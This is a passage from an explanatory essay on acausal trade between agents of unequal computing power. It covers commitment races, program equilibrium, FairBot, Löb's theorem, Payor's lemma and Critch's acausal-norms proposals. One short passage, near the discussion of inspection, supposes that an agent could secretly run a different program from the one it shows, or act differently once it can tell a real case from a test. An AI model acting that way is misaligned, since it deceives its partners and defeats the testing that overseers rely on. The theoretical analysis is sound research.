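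Agents would usually make better commitments if they thought for longer, and they would do better as a group if they all waited. But each can gain by committing sooner, while it still knows little about the others. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because other agents may be basing their decisions on what an agent thinks, so that agent cannot bluff.

Agents that only want to protect themselves from bullying can also end up worse off. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish anyone who demands too much. One counts anything above the Nash bargaining solution as too much, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war. In the resource bargain, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could entitle the weaker agent to as many as 2.92 units, compared with 1.67 under the Nash rule. If the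 weaker agent insisted on 2.92 and the stronger would allow it no more than 1.67, they would not trade, and both would miss out on gains available under either rule.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that people can seldom bind themselves completely, while an artificial agent could by altering its own code, and that concern for reputation may restrain such agents less. Another objection is that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the disaster. But agents in a commitment race gain an advantage by committing before they have thought that far ahead.

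### Deciding before simulating

The stronger agent might avoid exploitation by settling its policy before it learns what its partner will do. Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to choose policies: an agent that chooses a policy can always imitate one that reacts to each observation, but the reverse is not true. But choosing a policy doesn't prevent exploitation if the agent works out its partner's choice while it is still comparing policies. The agent in the number game, for example, follows updateless decision theory, which chooses policies, and it still writes 1.

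Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) suggests a way for the agent in Drescher's problem to decide early. The agent first looks for a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. Suppose the predictor predicts one-boxing only when it can prove that the agent will take one box. If the agent found a proof of that prediction, it would take both boxes and make the prediction false, so it cannot find such a proof at this stage if its reasoning is sound.

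The agent may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have filled that box. This proof is enough for it to choose one box. If it decides as soon as it finds the proof, it never uses enough computation to simulate the predictor, and its decision may then be simple enough for the predictor to work out.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an agent searching through all proofs up to some length would eventually find one that traces the predictor's steps. Nesov replied that the agent decides long before its search gets that far. Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no complete answer, and listed a formal proof that both parties would take the intended actions as an open problem.

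An agent that faced the problem many times might learn from experience to decide early. Suppose the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning only when the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent could then notice that it does well when it reasons with little computation and takes one box. It could also practise on smaller, similar problems before facing a partner for the first time. This would suit an acausal trade better, because the agent may never hear from its partner.

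A simpler proposal is for an agent to make its own commitment before simulating the other side, so that it has nothing to give in to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, relied on this idea. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought another part of the proposal might prevent a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

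In an acausal trade, refusing to simulate the weaker agent would also put the stronger agent at a disadvantage, because it could not tell cooperators from cheats. It could instead fix its terms first and then simulate the weaker agent to see whether that agent meets them. In the number game, the stronger agent would decide how to answer every possible number before finding out which one the human had written. The human would still need to know that the agent worked this way, and would have to learn this without being able to simulate it.

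## Can a weaker agent prove what it cannot simulate?

A weaker agent cannot run a stronger one to completion, but it may be able to prove what the stronger one will do, because a proof about a program can be far shorter than a run of it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists study this possibility by letting programs play on their owners' behalf. Each owner submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. The programs are in program equilibrium if neither owner can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004, though R. Preston McAfee had described such programs in 1984.

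The simplest program that achieves cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, they get 2 each. If one owner submits a different program, the other program defects and that owner gets at most 1, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

Programs that check each other's text can also enforce lopsided terms, so reading each other's code makes a bargain possible but doesn't determine its terms. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first would average 1.2 and the second 2.4. Both do better than under mutual defection, so each accepts these terms if the alternative is that the other always defects.

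Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. Strangers are very unlikely to write identical code. The programs' owners could agree on the exact text beforehand, but separated agents cannot.

### FairBot

A program called FairBot bases its choice on how its opponent will behave, however the opponent's code is worded. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues published FairBot in 2014, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. If FairBot's proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

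Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their proof searches can go far enough. Each can cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will, which looks like the regress that defeats mutual simulation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked roughly 100 computer scientists what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95 percent predicted that the searches would fail and the programs would defect.

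### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □p stand for the statement that p has a proof in some system, such as Peano Arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the system proves □p → p, then it also proves p. In symbols:

□(□p → p) → □p

The statement □p → p means "if p has a proof, then p is true". A consistent system can prove this statement only when it can prove p itself. For example, if Peano Arithmetic proved "if 1 = 2 has a proof, then 1 = 2", it would also prove that 1 = 2.

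For two FairBots, let p be the statement that both cooperate. If p has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p is true. This follows from the code, without knowing whether such a proof exists, so the system proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, it then proves p. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to □Ψ → p, or "if this sentence has a proof, then p". The argument then has four steps:

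1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → p has one too, because it is equivalent to Ψ. The system can also check the proof of Ψ, so □Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof of p.
2. If p has a proof, then p is true, as the FairBots' code shows.
3. It follows that if Ψ has a proof, then p is true. This is exactly what Ψ means, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, p is true.

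A related result, Payor's lemma, leads to cooperation by a shorter argument for programs with a slightly different rule.

Self-fulfilling proofs can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped, two of these programs defect against each other.

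*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when the trusting program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code turns it into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. An agent that wants mutual cooperation should therefore look for proofs of cooperation rather than proofs of defection.

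### Limited proof budgets

So far FairBot's search has had no limit, so no real computer could be sure of finishing it. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which a logic journal published in revised form in 2019, extends the result to limited searches. Let □[k] p stand for "p has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on the number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that

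□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),

where f is a function that grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for all k. For two FairBots with proof budget k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is simply k.

The threshold exists because one proof of fixed length can cover all large budgets. To apply it to a particular budget k, an agent only has to write in that number, which takes about log k characters. Even a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 binary digits. The argument also requires the system to prove that certain proofs exist, which takes more characters than the proofs themselves. Critch estimates that in an efficient system this multiplies their length by no more than a constant. The total length then grows in proportion to log k, so it fits within the budget once k is large enough.

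Duclaux and colleagues replaced this estimate with a computer-checked proof that the length grows at most like a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough, because (log k)¹⁶ is eventually smaller than k. But with logarithms to base 2 and no other constants, that happens only when k is above 10³². The true length may be far shorter. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

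Two programs can cooperate even if each can prove only that the other is likely to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. With large enough budgets, two of these programs both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 90 percent if q is 95 percent.

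### Agents with unequal budgets

Critch's cooperation theorem covers agents with different programs and budgets, provided they are "G-fair". Let ℓ be the length of the opponent's code, and let G be an increasing function. An agent with parameter k is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof, of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. A FairBot with this proof budget is one example.

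Let A and B be two kinds of G-fair agent, with parameters m and n. If G grows fast enough, there is a threshold r such that, for all m and n above r,

A_m(B_n) = B_n(A_m) = Cooperate.

The theorem places no limit on how far apart m and n can be. If r were a million, an agent with a parameter of two million could cooperate with one whose parameter was 10¹⁰⁰. Neither agent has to run the other, because both rely on the general fact that any two agents of these kinds cooperate if their parameters are above r. When the stronger agent's parameter increases, the weaker agent's proof only has to contain a longer number.

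This is the most direct positive result for agents with unequal computing power. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a simulator, the weaker agent had to judge how likely its partner was to be a conditional cooperator. Here it can prove from its partner's code that the partner will cooperate. The result also doesn't depend on a disputed decision theory. As Oesterheld notes in the AXRP interview, the programs follow their code without calculating expected payoffs.

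A proof budget can grow much more slowly than computing power, however. If an agent searches by trying every possible text, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a million times more computing power adds only three characters to its budget. Two agents with very unequal computing power would therefore have almost equal proof budgets, but any useful proof would probably be too long for either to find.

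Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter to the theorem. If both agents happened to try the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second, and the weaker agent would need only enough computing power to check it. But the details of the proof depend on both agents' code, so strangers could not store it in advance. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether two FairBots with a smarter search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and how much their code could differ.

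### The length of the opponent's code

The theorem requires G(ℓ) to be greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f grows fast enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The 2^ℓ appears because an agent's code has to contain its parameter, and code of length ℓ can contain a number as large as about 2^ℓ. If Critch's estimate of proof lengths is right, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, so f(2^ℓ) only has to grow faster than log 2^ℓ, which is proportional to ℓ. The budget then only has to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code.

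For example, suppose f(k) is log k × log log k, with logarithms to base 2. Then G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ log ℓ, which is about 60,000 characters for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code and about 120 million for one with a million. If the degree-16 bound were tight, G would have to grow faster than ℓ¹⁶, and doubling the length of the code would multiply the requirement by more than 65,000.

The weaker agent must therefore be able to read all of the stronger agent's code and have ample capacity left over. Reading a program can be much easier than running it, since a few lines of code can take the fastest computer a billion years to run. So a weaker agent could deal more easily with a partner that has a very fast machine than with one that has a very long program.

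Some long programs may be hard to analyse even for an agent that can read them in full. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Oesterheld and Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, treat the proofs as a simplified model of agents that have good beliefs about each other. Filan is unsure whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

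Some recent work has language models read the code instead. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to interpret an opponent's program approximately, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests them in games between programs that read each other's code. An approximate reading might suit a weaker agent, but it would give the agent only a probability that its partner was a conditional cooperator.

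### Proving that a search fails

Even when an opponent's code is short, its behaviour may depend on a proof search that finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving the search fails can take more characters than the search's length limit. One can always prove it by listing every text within the limit and checking that none is the required proof, but the list is exponentially long. Whether a much shorter proof exists depends on an open question, roughly whether a system can prove in about n characters that it has no contradiction of length n.

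In one of their examples, a program searches for a proof that its opponent is the trusting program described earlier, and cooperates unless it finds one. FairBot is a different program, so the search fails and the program cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove that the search fails. If both programs have the same budget, nobody knows whether that budget is large enough for FairBot's proof.

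This difficulty affects the weaker agent most. A stronger agent with an exponentially larger budget could prove that the weaker one's search fails, but the weaker one could not prove that the stronger one's search fails. A stronger agent that wants weaker ones to understand it should therefore cooperate because a search succeeds rather than because one fails.

### Knowing which program the partner runs

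Critch's theorem applies only if each agent has the other's code, and agents who have never been in contact have no obvious way to get it. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments, each player uses one of eight programs and is told how likely its opponent is to be using each of them. The player cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be using a program that the player would cooperate with if it knew the code.

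They measure transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When programs required a probability of 80 percent and the information reflected how opponents behave, full cooperation was possible in equilibrium at a transparency of 0.48 but not at 0.47. When they required only 50 percent, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, and when they required certainty, only full transparency was enough. In the researchers' simulations of populations where more successful programs spread, every population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds, and none did below them.

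A weaker agent might therefore cooperate without knowing which program its partner runs. But the information in these experiments always depended on the opponent's actual program. A distant agent's general knowledge of what kinds of agent exist would stay the same if its partner secretly switched programs. In this model, such knowledge counts as no transparency, so the players face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The model assumes, however, that one player can switch while the other's choice stays fixed, so it leaves out the superrational idea that similar agents will choose similar programs.

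### Simulation that stops at random

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a way for two agents to simulate each other without an endless regress. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a probability ε of ending the chain. The innermost program then cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

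This doesn't contradict the argument that two agents cannot each run the other to completion. Each agent simulates a new run of the other with fresh random numbers, not the run the other is carrying out.

If both programs use an ε of 1 percent, each starts a chain of 99 simulations on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, notes that this method can take a long time. A larger ε shortens the chain but weakens the incentive to cooperate. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that cooperates gives up 1 and gains 2(1 − ε) on average, so ε can be at most 1/2.

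A weaker agent can shorten the chain by itself, because the two programs can use different values of ε. If the stronger agent uses 1 percent and the weaker uses 40 percent, the weaker runs only about three simulations on average. But a higher ε is riskier. Against a partner that always defects, the weaker agent would average 0.6 instead of the 1 it could get by defecting. It still has to run its partner's program, which it can do only if that program needs little computation.

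With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all players the same sequence of random numbers, which makes all the simulations stop at the same point. Their programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. They also prove that simulation-based programs cannot sustain every such outcome without a shared sequence, which separated agents would find hard to arrange.

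### Do different robust programs cooperate?

Strangers may not choose the same method. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines four programs:

- FairBot
- a conditional FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's
- PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects
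- the program that simulates its opponent but cooperates outright with probability ε.

Oesterheld proves that any two of these programs cooperate and are in program equilibrium, as long as ε is not too large and PrudentBot isn't too strict. PrudentBot must allow for the fact that the simulating program sometimes cooperates with defectors. For example, if ε is 5 percent and PrudentBot requires a 96 percent chance that its opponent would defect against a defector, PrudentBot will always defect against the simulating program, which will then cooperate only 5 percent of the time. The program that cooperates only with exact copies doesn't achieve cooperation with any of the four.

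Unequal agents are especially well suited to a combination in which the stronger agent simulates its partner and copies the result, while the weaker one is a conditional FairBot. The weaker agent only needs to prove that if it cooperates, the stronger will too. It can see this from the stronger agent's code, so it cooperates. The stronger agent runs the weaker one's program, sees that it cooperates, and does the same. Only the stronger agent has to simulate anything, so there is no regress. Oesterheld's results set aside limits on proof length, but this proof is very short.

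FairBot definitely achieves mutual cooperation with only three of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, including itself. Its results with two others depend on the open question about failed searches.

### A stronger agent that makes itself easy to reason about

Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot rewards only cooperation it can verify. It defects against an opponent whose code is too complex for it to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. A stronger agent that wants to trade with weaker ones therefore has a reason to keep its policy simple. It could leave the decision to a short program, such as one that simulates its partner and copies the result, and use the rest of its abilities elsewhere.

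The stronger agent should also be careful about which axioms it uses. In the AXRP interview, Filan notes that if a program's proof system is too strong, others may find it hard to prove things about the program. The choice of axioms can even determine whether two parties reach the better outcome, as in the two cases with Peano Arithmetic and ZFC.

Short programs can still be surprising. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove that its cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, this program defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If the program defects, the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true because its first half is false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect and so make the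 statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

Even if the stronger agent's policy is simple, the weaker agent needs some assurance that the stronger one is following it. The stronger agent might appear to run a cooperative program while running another. Duclaux and colleagues consider a player who can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. They prove that in any equilibrium where neither player randomises its choice of program, this player's act must be a best response to the opponent's act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stronger agent with this ability would therefore defect. The weaker agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting, so it would defect too, and cooperation would break down even if only one agent can switch unseen.

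Institutions can deal with this problem through inspection. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose representatives examine each other's policies, culture and staff, and then sign a statement that both will cooperate. Separated agents cannot inspect each other. Testing a program on examples would not be enough either, because the program could behave differently in the real case if it could tell that case from a test.

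A weaker agent may still be able to prove that a distant partner running a certain program will return its cooperation. But it cannot prove from the code alone that its partner runs that program. It would need some other reason to expect stronger agents to choose such programs and leave them in control.

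## Can shared norms replace detailed models of each partner?

Agents who have never been in contact don't have each other's code, but they may still know a lot about agents in general. Andrew Critch argues in the 2023 essay *acausal normalcy* that this general knowledge is a better basis for acausal dealings than each other's code would be. He thinks agents should spend less effort on bargains with particular partners and more on finding rules of conduct that a whole population of distant agents could each work out and expect the others to follow. If Critch is right, a weaker agent may lose little by being unable to model a stronger one.

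### From single trades to norms

Critch starts from the usual story about acausal trade, in which one civilisation cares about animal welfare and another about beautiful paperclips. Each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until they agree that the first will make some paperclips and the second will give some animals happy lives. Critch accepts that the two have something to offer each other, but changes the rest of the story.

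The first change replaces simulation with written argument. A written argument can refer to itself, as the proofs about FairBot do, so it avoids the endless regress of nested simulations.

Next, Critch considers trade with the whole population of civilisations instead of a single partner. An agent that makes something only one distant civilisation wants can hope for a return only from that civilisation, but if many want it, they all have a reason to reward the agent for the same effort.

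Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates how large the gain could be. Each person can fund "self-sims", which only that person values, or "consensium", which everyone values. If they all fund self-sims, each has a utility of 1. If they all fund consensium, each has a utility of 1,000, as would happen, for instance, with a million people if each contribution to consensium was worth 0.001 to every one of them. Nobody would contribute alone, because they would give up 1 to gain 0.001. The example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, so the players still need some reason to expect one another to contribute. Their values must also partly overlap, because people with no shared values have nothing like consensium to fund, and people with identical values don't need to trade.

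Finally, Critch argues that civilisations can agree on what to tolerate as well as what to produce, for instance by ruling out acts that harm bystanders. A civilisation that objects to some kind of trade can refuse to take part in it, which Critch compares to an embargo. Each civilisation therefore has some influence over the rules. A common practice is an obvious candidate for agreement, and agreement makes it more common. Critch thinks humans have long attempted this sort of reasoning in moral philosophy and, to some extent, theology. He concludes that agreement about norms matters more than one-to-one trade, and that the norms would look fairly familiar.

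A sceptical reviewer commenting under *acausal normalcy* agrees with Critch that acausal trade would usually rely on abstract reasoning instead of literal simulation, and that it is useful to think about the population as a whole. But the reviewer questions which norms would result and whether Critch has the right mathematics.

### Norms about boundaries

Critch expects many acausal norms to be about respecting boundaries, though he doesn't offer a complete list. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, network firewalls, national borders and lasting separations between social groups. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Boundary norms therefore include a rule against entering someone's home without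 permission, but not a rule about copying each season's fashions.

Critch gives two reasons why distant agents might arrive at such norms independently. First, moral beings fundamentally depend on boundaries to exist and function, so nearly all of them have some boundary they want others to respect. Second, boundaries are easy to notice. Critch adds in a reply to a comment that someone considering a norm about a fence can easily imagine many others considering the same norm, because the fence is really there. A distant civilisation could not guess a fashion this way. Critch leaves the full argument for later. The reviewer finds the idea plausible but says Critch has produced few compelling mathematical models to support it.

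Critch also applies the idea to aliens, who should get consent before visiting Earth, and to civilisations that cannot affect one another, which should get consent before filling each other's surroundings with copies of themselves. Since separated civilisations cannot cross each other's borders directly, a boundary norm between them would mostly govern how each treats those within its own reach, such as weaker neighbours or minds that it simulates. The norm would benefit them and any distant civilisation that cares about them.

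### Payor's lemma

If everyone keeps a norm only because everyone else does, the reasoning seems circular. Critch's answer is a lemma by James Payor, which Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023). As before, □p means that p has a proof. Let ⊢ p mean that the system proves p. The lemma is then:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x is the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, so □x → x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The post calls a group with this property "trustworthy". The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy, and concludes that the group cooperates.

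The proof uses two rules. By necessitation, if the system proves p, it also proves □p. By distributivity, if p → q and p both have proofs, so does q.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Meaning for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True whatever x is | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1 and both rules | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
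| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | It is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4 and necessitation | It is verifiably trustworthy |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 | It cooperates |

Löb's theorem would lead directly from line 4 to line 6, but proving it requires constructing a sentence that refers to itself. The proof of Payor's lemma needs no such sentence. Critch counts about six lines of logic for the route through Payor's lemma and about 18 for the one through Löb's theorem.

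Critch uses the lemma to prove that a group of three agents will cooperate. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, and the group verifies something only if every member can prove it. Together, the agents' rules give the assumption in line 3, so all three cooperate. They would also cooperate if each looked for a proof that the others would cooperate, as FairBot does, but the proof would be longer because it would have to follow what each agent concludes about the others' conclusions.

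If all the agents use the same sound proof system, nobody can exploit those that cooperate only after proving □x → x, where x means "everyone cooperates" and □x means "x is provable". By Löb's theorem, the system proves □x → x only if it also proves x, so these agents cooperate only when everyone else will too. This protection can fail if the agents' axioms differ. Suppose one agent's axioms include the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, while another member uses only Peano Arithmetic and always defects. The first agent can prove that the second will never prove x, and therefore that □x → x holds trivially, so it cooperates with a defector. An agent with more proof power than its partners would therefore need an extra check.

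### From the lemma to a norm

For a norm, x can mean "we all support this norm" or "we all obey it". Critch thinks moral reflection follows the same pattern as the lemma. People consider the practice of supporting the norm on the condition that it survives reflection. If that practice itself survives reflection, they support the norm. The lemma shows that such reasoning can reach a conclusion in a few steps instead of repeating indefinitely.

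But the lemma doesn't favour any particular norm. The same six-line proof works if x is the statement that everyone paints their house green, or that everyone steals, as long as the assumption holds for that statement. The agents in Critch's theorem satisfy the assumption because of how they are programmed, and they can prove things about each other only if they know enough about each other's programs. Civilisations reflecting on ethics may not satisfy the assumption, and they don't have each other's programs. Critch infers that much of human morality works like this, but he says the resemblance is only very approximate. The lemma is a reply to the charge of circularity, not evidence that any acausal norm exists.

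The reviewer doubts that proofs are the right model of acausal trade. Searching for proofs takes far too much computation, and nobody knows a natural way to extend proof-based arguments far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer still expects superrationality to have some other mathematical justification.

The lemma has the advantage of assuming little. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a 2023 post, notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning any extension of ordinary logic that includes the two rules above. In some of these logics, □ stands for certain belief instead of formal proof. It cannot simply stand for confident belief, because distributivity then fails. Someone who is 95 percent sure of p, and 95 percent sure that p implies q, may be only 90 percent sure of q. A distant agent's beliefs about others are likely to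 be uncertain in this way.

### One argument instead of many models

In the earlier bargain over resources, the stronger agent could not trade profitably if modelling its partner used 8/3 units or more (m ≥ 8/3). Suppose a detailed model of each partner uses 10 units, so no trade is worthwhile. If a single argument that uses 30 units covers thirty similar partners, it uses only 1 unit per partner, and they can all trade. Detailed modelling uses another 10 units for each additional partner, while the argument uses 30 units however many partners it covers.

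The weaker agents also have to work out the norm, and they may have very little computing power, so a norm can include them only if the reasoning behind it is short. Critch expects norms to tolerate slow learners, because everyone would probably prefer norms they can discover in the time available. A very powerful agent would have less reason to care about this than a weak one.

An argument can be accurate about a class of agents but wrong about many of its members. In a later essay, Critch gives the example of predicting a traffic jam on a bridge without knowing who will be stuck in it. Suppose each of 10,000 agents independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping a norm. The share that keeps it will almost certainly be between 89 and 91 percent, though someone who predicts that every agent will keep it will be wrong about roughly one in ten. The accuracy of the group prediction depends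 on the agents varying independently. If the observer has misunderstood how all of them reason, having more agents doesn't correct the error.

The stronger agent might still want detailed models to avoid helping cheats. If a proportion p of its partners comply and it gives each partner x units, a detailed model saves it (1 − p)x units per partner on average. If p is 90 percent and x is 5/3, the saving is 1/6 of a unit. A detailed model is then worth adding only if it uses less than that.

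If the stronger agent helps a whole class of weaker agents because most of them comply with a norm, any single member can cheat and still receive help. A coarse model of the class therefore supports cooperation only if something, such as evidential cooperation, links each member's choice to the help it receives. Members also need to know which norm to follow.

### Schelling points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but have not arranged a time or place, and both know that they cannot contact each other. They will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to make the most obvious choice. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. A coarse model of a person is more accurate when there is a Schelling point, because people trying to match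 each other set aside many of their individual preferences.

Critch applies this idea to norms in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He imagines asking beings from a vast range of civilisations whether stealing is good or bad, with each trying to give the most common answer. He argues that they would say "bad", because anyone with plans needs some stable control over resources, and a civilisation that approved of stealing would have to put a lot of effort into guarding them. It is hard to think of an equally simple argument for "good". The beings would notice this, expect others to notice it, and settle on "bad".

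The most common answer can be easier to predict in a large population than in a small one. Suppose each member independently has a 60 percent chance of finding "bad" the more obvious answer. The chance that most members do so is about 75 percent in a group of 11 and about 98 percent in a group of 101. As people become more confident about the common answer, more of them are willing to act on it, which raises everyone's confidence further. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. It occurs only if one answer has a noticeable lead at the start.

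Unequal computing power can lead agents to different answers. In one of Critch's examples, 10 percent of a population says "good" for a simple reason, 20 percent says "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 percent says "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. A weaker agent that can follow only the simple reasons would think "bad" led by two to one, when "good" actually led by four to one. The stronger agents could choose the answer that weaker ones can find, but they have little need to if there are enough of them to agree among themselves.

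The answer also depends on the wording of the question. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* considers a civilisation that forbids stealing from its own members but is happy to steal from outsiders. It might treat stealing from members and stealing from outsiders as separate questions, and think that the common answer is "bad" to the first and "good" to the second. Critch's essay argues that such a civilisation could still see why larger groups would need the same norm, even if it chose not to follow it. But a stronger agent can agree that stealing is bad without treating a weaker one as an insider, in which case the norm doesn't help the weaker agent.

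### Serving what cooperators value on average

In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent also deals with the population as a whole. It estimates what the cooperating agents value on average and serves that, without having to predict any particular agent. If it decides to cheat, its decision is evidence that many similar agents will cheat too. An ordinary coarse model lacks this link between the agent's choice and the choices of others.

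The evidence about any one stranger may be very weak. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls. Similarly, an agent's choice may be unlikely to go together with any given stranger's choice but almost certain to go together with the choices of many strangers.

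Adding more agents doesn't by itself make cooperation more worthwhile. Suppose each of N agents has one unit of resources, which is worth 1 if spent on its owner's goal and 3 if spent on another agent's. If all of them cooperate and share their help equally, each receives 3 in total, whether N is ten or ten billion. If one agent's decision to cooperate raises the expected share of others who cooperate by e, that agent expects to gain 3e and gives up 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if e is more than 1/3.

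When goals overlap, a much weaker link between people's choices is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In the example with a million people and consensium, everyone cooperating is worth 1,000 to each person instead of 3, so e only has to be above about 0.001. This supports Critch's advice to produce things that many civilisations want.

Estimating what distant agents value is difficult. An agent can use its own values as one sample and consider which goals evolution tends to produce, but Oesterheld expects this to provide only weak evidence in some cases. He recommends fairly general measures, such as promoting cooperation and moral pluralism. An estimate of the agents' average values can be useful even if no agent holds them. If half the cooperators want staples and half want green objects, the average agent wants both, and making green staples serves everyone.

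Knowing too much about a partner can undermine this kind of cooperation, as it did in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem. Once a stronger agent has seen a weaker one's choice, its own decision gives it no further evidence about that choice, so it needs to settle its policy before looking. The weaker agent hasn't seen the stronger one's choice, so its own decision may still give it evidence about what the stronger agent will do. The stronger agent's decision remains evidence about the agents it has not simulated, so it may have a reason to cooperate with the population even after losing its reason to cooperate with one partner.

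An agent can also be repaid by someone other than the agent it helped. Suppose that, because of differences in what they know, Alice can treat her choice as evidence about Bob's, Bob can treat his as evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie can treat his as evidence about Alice's, but none of them can do the reverse. If each person helps the one who has this evidence about their choice, Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. A stronger agent could take part in such a circle without getting anything back from the agent it helps.

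### Is simulation still worth its cost?

One commenter on Critch's essay compared coarse models of distant civilisations to ideas such as "government" and "economy", which let people predict a society without modelling everyone in it, but conceded that some of the stronger arguments for such models rest on the physics of this universe and might not apply elsewhere. Another commenter doubted that coarse models would work for acausal trade in general, and suspected that trading with arbitrary partners requires perfectly accurate simulations of them. This is a serious objection for trade with arbitrary partners, but Critch's proposal needs only partners who reason in fairly common ways. The proposal offers little to an agent that wants to trade with a very unusual partner.

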